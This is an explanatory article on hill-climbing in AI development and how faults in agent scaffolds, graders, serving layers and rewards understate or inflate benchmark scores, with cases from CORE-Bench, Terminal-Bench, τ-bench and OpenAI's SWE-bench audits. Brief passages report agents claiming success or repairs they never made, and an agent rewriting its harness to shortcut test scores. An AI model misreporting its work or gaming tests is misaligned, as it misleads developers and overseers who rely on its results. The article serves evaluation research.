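# Hill-climbing on measurable objectives in AI development, and how errors in scaffolds, graders and rewards lose or hide capability

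## What is hill-climbing in AI development, and what stands between a model and its score?

AI developers improve their models, and the products that run on them, largely by changing something, running the changed system on a fixed set of tests, and keeping the change if the score goes up. Engineers call this hill-climbing, after a search algorithm that starts from one solution and keeps taking small steps that improve it. In *An Engineer's Guide to AI Code Model Evals*, the Google engineer Osmani (2025) explains the name with a landscape where each point is a version of a model and its height is that version's test score.

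A model's score also depends on the tests, the program that runs them, the code that marks the answers and the tools the model uses. People write all of these, and any of them can contain a mistake. A mistake may hide an ability the model has or make it appear to have one it lacks. Developers keep whatever raises the score, so the mistake also influences what they build next.

Laboratories describe their own work as hill-climbing. Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), is subtitled "Building a Hill-Climbing Machine". The machine consists of the data pipelines, training infrastructure, rewards, evaluation suites and safety tests that together turn model development into "an empirical optimization loop". In *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026), Suleyman, who heads the division, summarises its practice as "we ablate, we measure, we document". An ablation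 removes one component or instruction at a time to see what each contributes. In *Lecture 12* of his course on training language models, Lambert estimates that laboratories hill-climb on about 50 prioritised evaluations and report a public subset at the end. He cites no source for the figure, and he adds that no laboratory discloses which public benchmarks it climbed on and which it held out.

### The loop

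A round starts with the metric, the number that the team wants to optimise. It may be a pass rate on a benchmark, the time a reply takes, or its cost. Choosing it already settles priorities. During pre-training, when a model learns to predict a large body of text, Microsoft AI compares candidate designs on nearly 40 internal benchmarks and combines the results into one figure:

Target = 0.5 × coding + 0.175 × STEM + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × multilingual

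Coding carries half the weight, so a one-point gain there offsets a one-point loss in each of the other four categories. Microsoft AI scores these benchmarks by the probability the model gives to the correct text. A model can fail tests that need a formatted answer over trivial errors, such as a missing wrapper around the final number or the wrong kind of line break.

Next the team measures the current system to get a baseline, reads through the failures and changes one thing, which can be almost anything. Osmani mentions changing the model's architecture, rewording the prompt and adding training examples, which alter its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Apple's *Improve your prompts by hill-climbing with Evaluations*, a session for app developers, describes adding a tool as another such change. The team then reruns the tests, compares the two scores, and keeps or discards the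 change.

Apple's worked example shows why the advice is to change one thing at a time. A developer wants a model's grades for book tags to agree with his own, so he rewrites its instructions. A more detailed prompt improves agreement on the tags' relevance but worsens it on their usefulness. He keeps the prompt and copies it into the baseline before rewriting the scoring criteria, so that the next two versions he compares differ only in their criteria. Microsoft AI also adds accepted changes to its next baseline. It tests each candidate change on a series of models of increasing size, since a gain on a small model often shrinks on a larger one. It reports the result as an efficiency gain, where a value of 1.3 means that the old design would need 30% more computation to do as well.

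Cline's *A practical guide to hill climbing* describes how three people at the company, which makes a coding agent, improved its score on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Over a weekend, they ran the agent on the tasks, sorted the failures by cause and shipped fixes. The score rose from 47% to 57% with the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Many of the failures came from ordinary software faults. A ten-minute default limit cut off long jobs, error codes from failed commands never reached the model, and the agent reported success without checking that it had produced the required files. Six runs of one unchanged configuration had scored between 43% and 49%, so a gain of two or three points from a single run could be luck, but the ten-point rise is larger than that spread.

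Software can now do the hill-climbing too. *Bad Genius* (2026) describes Meta-Harness, a system in which a coding agent rewrites the software around a fixed model, using earlier code, scores and execution records. The paper warns that the agent can write a shortcut to a higher test score directly into that software.

Developers put up with these problems because without tests they would have to guess. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes teams without tests as "flying blind" when users complain that an agent has got worse, because they cannot tell a real decline from noise. These teams also need weeks to try out a new model that a team with tests can adopt in days. Anthropic advises starting with capability tests, which measure what an agent can do well. These should contain tasks that the agent mostly fails, to give the team "a hill to climb". The team should also run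 regression tests, made up of tasks that the agent already handles and should pass nearly every time. A lower score on these suggests that a change to the system has made the agent worse. Once an agent passes a capability test reliably, the test can move into the regression set.

Regression tests catch cases where hill-climbing damages something the main metric doesn't measure. They don't help with hill-climbing's other classic weakness, getting stuck at a local peak, where every small change lowers the score even though a quite different design would do better.

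### From one coding task to a leaderboard number

Anthropic defines a task as a set of inputs and criteria for success, and a trial as one attempt at a task. In its coding example, the task is to fix a login system that lets visitors in when the password field is empty.

The evaluation harness is the program that runs each trial. It sets up a runtime environment, usually a sealed container with an operating system, the project's files and limits on memory and time, and then passes the instruction to the agent. Every trial should start from a clean copy of this environment.

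An agent consists of a model and an agent scaffold. The model takes in text and produces text. The scaffold writes the prompt, lists the available tools, reads the model's reply, runs any command in it and feeds the result back to the model. This repeats until the model finishes or the scaffold stops it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists context building, tool calls, parsing, retries, summarising and stopping as design decisions that affect every agent score. Many engineers call the scaffold an agent harness, which is easy to confuse with the evaluation harness.

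To fix the login problem, the model would probably open the relevant file, add a check for empty passwords and run some tests. Each of its replies also passes through a serving layer, which includes the company that hosts the model, the software that runs it, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that some hosts returned empty or truncated replies. A grader cannot distinguish these from a model's failure to answer.

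When the trial ends, the harness has a transcript, the full record of outputs, tool calls and results. It can also inspect the outcome, which is the state of the files after the agent has finished. The two can differ, since an agent may report a repair that it never made. A grader then determines whether the attempt succeeded. Here it could be a pair of tests that submit an empty and a missing password and check that the system refuses both. Code graders like this are fast and cheap, but they often reject correct answers that take an unexpected form. A second model with a written rubric handles varied answers better but is less consistent. Human graders are slow and expensive, and Anthropic uses them mostly to calibrate the automated ones. A false negative is a correct attempt that the grader marks as wrong, and a false positive is a wrong attempt that it marks as correct.

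The last step is to combine the task results into a score. In Cline's Terminal-Bench runs, a passed task counts as 1, a failed task counts as 0, and the score is the mean, so 57.3% corresponds to 51 passes out of 89. The score also depends on how evaluators handle attempts that broke down, which a leaderboard doesn't show. When Epoch AI compared hosting companies, it retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, because of infrastructure trouble.

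*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) treats the evaluation harness as software to be tested and the score as one of its outputs. In an extreme case, the model barely affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that language models had mean scores of 97.5 on a test where a rule-based script with no language model scored 96.8.

### Counting successes over repeated trials

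Agents behave differently from run to run, so a score also depends on how many trials the evaluators run and how they count them. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

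pass^k = p^k

Anthropic's example is an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three trials, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time (pass^3 = 0.75³) and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³). Pass@k suits a programmer who can review several proposed solutions and pick one that works. Pass^k is a better measure for an agent that deals with customers, who expect it to work every time.

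Evaluators have to estimate p. Lambert gives the usual method for pass@k, which comes from the paper on OpenAI's Codex model. The evaluator runs n trials, where n is at least k, counts the c successes, computes 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), and averages the result over tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k trials picked at random from the n are all failures. With two successes in eight trials, the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 20/56, or about 64%. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into the first formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives about 58%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

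A benchmark average also hides how consistently an agent solves each task. An agent with a pass@1 of 50% has a pass^3 of 50% if it always solves the same half of the tasks, but 12.5% if it has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt.

### Lost capability and inflated scores

A model's underlying capability is what it can do with a suitable scaffold and a fair test. Its measured score is its result on an evaluation, and its delivered performance is what users get from it in the scaffold the developer shipped. Software mistakes can make these three differ in several ways.

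A benchmark score can understate what a model can do. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random elements, so their results could not be matched exactly. With these problems fixed and a less constrained scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic reported these results for its own model, and its account does not show how much of the gain came from fixing the test and how much from changing the scaffold.

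The shipped scaffold can also block a capability that the model has. In that case the score may be accurate. Cline's 47% fairly measured what its agent could do on those tasks at the time. The fault was in the product, and users would have run into it even if no one had run a benchmark. Delivered performance can even fall after release while the weights stay the same, as happened with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

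A faulty reward can train capability away. In reinforcement learning, each attempt earns a reward, a score that the training program uses to change the model's weights so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. If the grader that rejected "96.12" had supplied the reward, training would have pushed the model away from sensibly rounded answers. Repairing a grader or a scaffold brings back hidden or blocked ability at once, but after training on a faulty reward, the developer has to retrain the model or return to an earlier version because the weights have changed. Lambert observes that training and evaluation increasingly share the same environment code, so one bug can distort both.

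A score can also overstate ability. Chen examined τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations that grades an agent partly by the final state of a database. To compute the correct final state, the benchmark's reward function resets the database and replays a reference solution, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterward. The benchmark's own first reading was unaffected because it captured the agent's result before the reset. Chen's harness, however, scored each session separately after it ended, when the database already held the right answer. It recorded a success rate of 94.3% over 4,320 trials, but replaying the agents' recorded actions on a clean database gave 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points and changed which one ranked first. Errors that inflate scores probably survive longer, since a low score prompts someone to read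 transcripts and a high one seldom does.

### Goodhart's law and plain mistakes

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, apply it to benchmarks. Once developers optimise for a test, a model can score higher by exploiting the test without learning the ability it is meant to measure.

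The law describes a metric that works as its designers intended but is still a poor proxy for the goal. ROUGE, a common metric for summaries, counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. That count can be correct even when the summary gives a wrong date. Anthropic ran into the same problem with web search, where testing only whether an agent searches when it should produces an agent that searches for almost everything.

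A team can also compute a sensible metric wrongly, even without optimisation pressure. Anthropic cites an example from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Some of METR's tasks told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to exceed that score, so models that followed the instruction scored worse than models that ignored it. Fixing the bug corrects an error like this, whereas a poor proxy needs a different metric or a broader set of tests. The two problems overlap during hill-climbing, because if a grader accepts some wrong answers, a process that keeps whatever raises the score will tend to find them.

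## How much does the scaffold change what a model can do?

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% because of two changes, which the team that runs the benchmark measured in turn. CORE-Bench is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that tests many models under shared conditions. Each task gives an agent the code and data of a published paper in computer science, social science or medicine. In the hardest version, the agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results.

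HAL had run its models in CORE-Agent, a scaffold it built to compare them under the same conditions. Opus 4.5 scored 42% there. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, looked into the result, ran the same model in Claude Code and got 78%, which was 36 points higher. HAL explains in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that it checked his work over three days and corrected the grading, which raised the score another 17 points to 95%.

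### The CORE-Bench gain in two parts

The first grading fault was in how the HAL team set the accepted range for numerical answers. The team ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain a further result 95% of the time. The range narrows as the three results get closer, so when they were identical it shrank to a single point, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. Other tasks had ambiguous wording, and Opus 4.5 sometimes reached a correct answer by a method the team had not expected. The team read the model's responses on eight such tasks and marked all of them correct. It removed a ninth task because the paper's code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works.

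The percentages on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard correspond to 19 of 45 tasks, then 35 of 45, then 42 of 44. Regrading added seven passes, not eight, so one of the nine affected tasks had probably already counted as a pass.

The leaderboard gives a corrected score only for the Claude Code run, so it's unclear how much a fair grader would have raised CORE-Agent's 42%. The increase would probably have been smaller than Claude Code's, since an agent that seldom finishes a task submits few correct answers that could be wrongly rejected. HAL similarly notes that the best agents scored about 20% when it built the benchmark, and that many of the grading errors showed up only once agents were good enough to run into them.

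Carlini's scaffold was also cheaper. The Claude Code run cost $87, while the leaderboard's two 42% entries for Opus 4.5 cost $153 and $169. Three other Claude models ran in both scaffolds, and HAL did not correct the grading for any of these scores:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −4 |
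| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +16 |

Opus 4.1 did better in the older scaffold, but this is weak evidence because the gap is four tasks and each figure comes from one run. Even if the two runs disagreed on only those four tasks, all four would favor the same scaffold by chance one time in eight. The contrast between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 is 20 tasks out of 45, which is much harder to attribute to chance. A developer who had chosen a scaffold by testing Opus 4.1 would have kept CORE-Agent and lost nearly half of what Opus 4.5 could do.

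HAL offers two possible explanations for this. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

### How a scaffold blocks a model

Models learn to call tools in particular formats, and a scaffold may require a different one. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tested 14 models on 309 problems in two formats. In one, the model fills in a structured form called JSON. In the other, it writes a short program that calls the tools as functions. Two GPT-5.6 models scored 10.6 points higher with programs, while the gains for five Anthropic models ranged from 0 to 6.5 points. But on problems that needed several calls at once, programs did 14.1 points worse on average. The paper treats only the patterns across models as reliable, because it did not correct individual models'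 results for the number of comparisons.

Training a model in one scaffold adapts it to that scaffold. In *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, solved 32.8% of SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code and 39.5% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. After reinforcement learning in Claude Code, it gained 4.6 points there, reaching 37.4%, and 1.7 points in mini-SWE-agent, reaching 41.2%. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a more extreme case, in which models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when they moved to another. Developers can reduce this dependence by training on many scaffolds. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax, describes training software that works with hundreds of scaffolds and thousands of tool formats.

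A scaffold can also throw away text that the model needs. MiniMax's M2 model writes out its reasoning before each tool call and builds on it in later turns. A correct scaffold adds three things to the conversation after each turn: the reasoning, the tool call and the tool's result. Many scaffolds kept only the last two, so the model had to work out its plan again every time. According to MiniMax (2025), the main reason was that a widely used OpenAI interface has no way to send earlier reasoning back to the model. The company measured what this cost:

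| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 |

These are the company's own figures, and it does not state how many runs they come from. The 2.2-point gap on SWE-bench Verified could easily be noise. Liu and Han cite a study in which scores from ten runs of the same setup on that benchmark varied by up to 6 points. The 23-point gap on τ²-bench is less likely to be noise.

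Text can also go missing in the serving layer. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, offers its Kimi K2 model through its own service and publishes the weights for others to host. An engineer ran the model on vLLM, a popular open-source program for hosting models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that, on a test of about 4,000 requests, the model produced 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's service and 218 on vLLM.

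The engineer traced the difference to three faults. First, vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model continued with plain text instead of starting a reply. For security reasons, vLLM ignores settings that the model's files do not declare by name, and the setting that adds the marker was one of these. Second, vLLM turned empty messages into lists, which appeared in the prompt as stray code. Third, its parser rejected usable tool calls when their labels had a slightly unusual form, such as "search:2" without the expected prefix. Fixes, mostly to the files that come with the model, raised the number of valid calls to 971. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered, which Moonshot's service prevents by restricting what the model can write.

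Moonshot AI now publishes tests for other companies that host its models. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists checks on tool calls, image inputs and long answers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a broader study of companies that host openly published models, concludes that a model's name is not enough to identify the service a customer gets. Results can also differ between a developer's own products. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven systems on nine benchmarks and found accuracy 3.4 points lower on average through the chat interface than through the programming interface.

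Limits on length, steps or time can stop a model that was on course to succeed. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold, and in Claude Code. Both cap the length of a single response. When a response hit the cap, Claude Code asked the model to continue and OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 trials ended that way, and 33 of them failed. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds in the study. Liu and Han then raised the cap and reran the 73 tasks where this had happened, twice with each cap. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

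A related problem is that the conversation can outgrow the model's context window. mini-SWE-agent never shortens its history, and with the same model, 11 of 45 trials on hard tasks overflowed. Most were on tasks the model also failed in other scaffolds, so preventing the overflow would probably have added few passes.

Instructions written for one setting can conflict with the job in another. METR ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on tasks with no user present, and the model often ended by offering further help. Claude Code's prompts encourage to-do lists. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR's researcher guesses that the model was reluctant to untick completed items.

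Some obstacles are bugs. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) ran one model, Kimi K3, in five scaffolds and found that several started SWE-bench tasks in the wrong Python environment. The model then spent many turns on import errors.

HAL's idea that detailed guidance holds back stronger models has only indirect support. Liu and Han cite a study in which capable models did as well with a bare command line as with a fuller set of tools, and at lower cost. They also cite one in which software for managing context nearly doubled a small model's score when it had little room for context. Together, these studies suggest that extra support helps when a model lacks something it needs, and otherwise adds expense without benefit. However, *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) ran five models in seven scaffolds on a single software task and found that the choice of scaffold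 mattered most for the smallest model. The paper notes that this contradicts the common view that weaker models need more elaborate support.

### Comparisons that found little difference

If scaffolds often lower models' scores by a third, specialised products like Claude Code should beat simple scaffolds by a wide margin. METR tested this in February 2026 by comparing models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete about half the time. METR's usual scaffolds are ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and sees the result, and Triframe, which generates several actions at each step and has the model rate them. METR compared Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex.

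METR compared the scaffolds using bootstrap sampling, in which it redrew its results at random many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. A figure near 50% means the two scaffolds performed about equally. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second leans towards Triframe, METR's own scaffold.

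METR checked whether its comparison had been unfair to the products. Its scoring code had disqualified some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. It also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the result barely changed. The comparison may still be unfair, because METR tested GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI trained specifically for Codex, and because both products are built for work in which a person checks in regularly.

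Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences in pass rate. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. The pass rates were 48%, 50% and 50% with Qwen, and 38%, 46% and 46% with MiniMax. The 8-point gap with MiniMax had a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18 points, which includes both no effect and a large one.

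The scaffolds differed far more in token use. OpenCode used about 1.1 million tokens for each task that Qwen solved, roughly 40 times the 28,000 or so used by a scaffold called Goose. The true ratio is probably lower. An agent normally sends its instructions and the whole conversation so far with every turn, but Goose's total works out to only about 750 tokens per turn. Even mini-SWE-agent, which sends very little, starts each step with about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. Goose may be leaving repeated input out of its count, and Vats and Golev say differences in token accounting probably explain part of the gap.

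They also found that the scaffolds failed in different ways, regardless of the model. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. OpenHands more often submitted wrong answers or used up its turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. A pass rate doesn't show these differences, but they matter to programmers, who can more easily deal with an agent that gives up than with one that submits a plausible but wrong answer.

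None of these comparisons shows how much a score would have moved if nothing had changed. Liu and Han measured that directly. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated many of the runs without altering anything. For each pair of runs they counted the flips, meaning tasks that passed in one and failed in the other. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the results were:

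- rerunning the same model in the same scaffold flipped 13% of tasks
- switching the scaffold also flipped 13%
- switching the model flipped 26%

These are medians. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. No scaffold was best for every model.

Liu and Han still found real effects in certain pairings. OpenCode was well behind with Qwen3.8-27B, as described above. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. That 14-point lead shrank to under 2 points on the larger set. A test with 45 tasks would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time, so many published scaffold gains are too small to measure reliably with the number of tasks used.

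Cost varied more, though much less than 40-fold. With one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, and with others the gap was under 10%. The lightest scaffold was not always the cheapest. mini-SWE-agent sends the least text per step, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and used more tokens overall.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026) ran three models in three scaffolds. Across 642 tasks, the task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold hardly mattered for two of the models, but the third, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in a scaffold called Pi than in the other two.

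Years of work on one scaffold may not raise its scores either. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested successive releases of a scaffold with the same model and found that quality rose and fell with particular changes. Liu and Han, describing that study, say that 35 consecutive releases brought no significant gain and nearly doubled token use. They found something similar in Claude Code. With a release from a year earlier, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result on the hard set.

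### Why CORE-Bench came out differently

The most likely explanation is that CORE-Agent was a poor fit for Opus 4.5, and that the other studies mostly compared scaffolds that already worked. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent have many users, who would have complained about a fault that halved performance. METR also chose its default scaffolds with some care. It used ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5 because each model had done better with that scaffold in preliminary tests.

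How well someone connects a scaffold to a benchmark can matter more than the scaffold itself. Liu and Han describe a five-scaffold comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54-point gap is larger than the one on CORE-Bench, and a reader who saw only the first score would have underestimated the model.

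HAL's other explanation, that Anthropic tuned Opus 4.5 for Claude Code, fits less well. METR found that the model did just as well in ReAct, a plain loop, as in Claude Code. If Opus 4.5 depended on Claude Code, it should have done worse in ReAct. The later Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't show this dependence either. It solved 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. This suggests that CORE-Agent was holding Opus 4.5 back, and that almost any competent scaffold would have recovered much of the loss. Running Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench in ReAct would test this.

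The tasks are probably part of the reason. SWE-bench tasks start in a prepared environment, and the agent mainly has to read and edit code. In CORE-Bench, the agent has to install old software, wait for programs that can take up to 45 minutes, and read numbers off figures. A scaffold can fail at more points, for example through a time limit on commands like the one that hurt Cline's agent. HAL hasn't published an analysis of why CORE-Agent's runs failed, so this is a guess.

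So for a developer who already uses a well-tested scaffold, switching to another will usually change the bill more than the success rate. The large gains come from finding a fault, and a model that uses a new output format or works for longer can expose a fault that older models never triggered.

### Scaffolds that do the model's work

A scaffold can also raise scores so much that it hides what the model cannot do. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, the paper in which a script without a language model nearly matched the best agents, explains how. Its benchmark asks an agent to collect trade records from an unreliable online service. The agent has to fetch every page, retry failed requests, delete duplicates, remove rows that contain totals and submit the cleaned records. The researchers varied how much of this the scaffold did:

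- At level L0, the scaffold does all of it, and the model only fills in a template.
- At L1, the scaffold handles the pages and the final file, and the model decides whether to retry or skip after an error.
- At L2, the model does everything.

They scored the submitted records by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of correct records that the agent found. On a task with many duplicates, seven models at L0 submitted identical data and all scored 1. At L2, four of them still scored 1, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0. Across five tasks at L2, the average scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974, with Claude Fable 5 the highest.

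L0 is the best product of the three because it gives a user of GPT-4o-mini perfect results, but it isn't a test of the model. A company that compared models at L0 could correctly conclude that the cheapest one was good enough for this job, but it would be wrong to expect that model to cope with a job that nobody had written a scaffold for.

L2 is also flawed because its results mix poor decisions with clerical failures. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records at L1 but submitted an empty file at L2. The researchers designed L1 to separate the two kinds of failure, but it didn't work. No model chose to skip in 120 trials, so the one decision left to the models could not be used to distinguish between them.

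The same paper tested τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, which comes with four scaffolds. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last of three models in another. With 15 tasks and one trial of each, the differences were not statistically significant, and the paper presents them only as estimates.

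### Capability elicitation

Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do have to search for a scaffold that brings it out. This search is called capability elicitation, and it matters most in safety testing, where a low score may falsely reassure people. Users may find better prompts after release, and anyone who obtains the weights can fine-tune them. In a post on scaffolds, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that some improvements made after pre-training, including scaffolds, were worth as much as 10 to 100 times more pre-training computation. The small differences between good scaffolds in 2026 suggest that there is now less to gain on coding tasks, though they show little about other work.

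METR's guidelines from 2024 set out a procedure. Evaluators first improve the agent on a set of development tasks, then measure it on separate test tasks. They sort its failures into three groups:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a token limit that is set too low, and an agent that submits without checking its work. Evaluators should fix these even during the final test, or count the run as a success.
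- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept. Evaluators should try to reduce them on the development tasks and then accept whatever remains.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may make fewer mistakes but run out of tokens. Evaluators can either fix these during the final test, as they would spurious failures, or make a reasonable attempt to fix them on the development tasks and then accept whatever remains.

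METR describes these categories as informed guesses that it had not tested in a full evaluation. How a failure is classified also depends on how thoroughly someone investigates it. Opus 4.5's failures in CORE-Agent might have seemed real until Carlini tried another scaffold.

Under the guidelines, evaluators with several scaffolds should use the one that performs best. They should choose it using the development tasks, because choosing it from the final test scores would inflate the result, since the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. METR also treats it as a warning sign if a new model is noticeably worse than its predecessors at basic agent skills such as following instructions and using tools. HAL's first results came close to this, with Opus 4.5 scoring 42% and the older Opus 4.1 scoring 51% in the same scaffold.

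## How do faulty tasks and graders misstate a model's ability?

Fairer grading accounted for the last 17 points of Opus 4.5's gain on CORE-Bench. Grading faults remain even in benchmarks that experts have checked. In 2026 OpenAI audited two of the most widely used coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and concluded that neither was a sound measure of the best models' ability.

Each task in both benchmarks comes from a change that a developer made to a real software project, along with the tests the developer wrote for it. The agent gets the code as it was before the change and a description of what to fix or add, then submits a patch (a set of edits). The grader runs new tests, which fail on the old code and should pass on the repaired code, and regression tests, which should pass on both. The agent has to pass all the tests without seeing them.

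The developers who wrote these tests wanted to check their own change, often after long discussions with colleagues. They weren't trying to write tests that every correct solution would pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, describes four main kinds of fault:

- An overly strict test demands a detail that the task never mentions, such as the name of a helper function. It causes false negatives, because working solutions fail.
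- An underspecified prompt leaves out something that the hidden tests check and that the agent could not reasonably infer. It also causes false negatives, if "correct" means doing everything the prompt asked.
- A misleading prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. An agent that follows it gets a false negative, while an agent that disobeys it may pass.
- A low-coverage test checks too little of the requested feature. It causes false positives, because incomplete solutions pass.

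A prompt can be misleading because of a single character. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project that asks for one space where the hidden test expects two.

### Two tasks that fail correct solutions

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the report on the earlier audit, gives an example of an overly strict test. The task, pylint-4551, involves a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. A user complained that the tool ignored type hints, the notes in the code specifying what kind of value a variable holds. If the code declares that "a" is a string, the diagram should show that.

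The developer who fixed this wrote a new helper function called `get_annotation`, a name the user never mentioned in the complaint. The tests import it by name at the top of the file, so if it doesn't exist, Python stops with an import error before running any test in that file. An agent could make the tool read type hints correctly and still fail because it put the code in a function with another name.

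The other example, sympy-18199, has an underspecified prompt. A function in a mathematics library finds the values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is always a solution, but the function left it out. The prompt describes only this omission, whereas the developer's original change fixed three problems with the function, and the tests cover all three. According to OpenAI, models often added the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two problems, which the prompt didn't mention.

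### What the two audits found

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because it knew that the original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained unfair tests and vague descriptions. It had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each problem, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

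OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). By OpenAI's percentages, about 49 had overly strict tests, 26 had tests for behaviour that the description left out, and 7 had other faults. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

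The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed. o3 regularly passed the other 362, so their tests accept at least some solutions. This selection also made the audit likely to miss weak tests, because models tend to pass tasks that have them.

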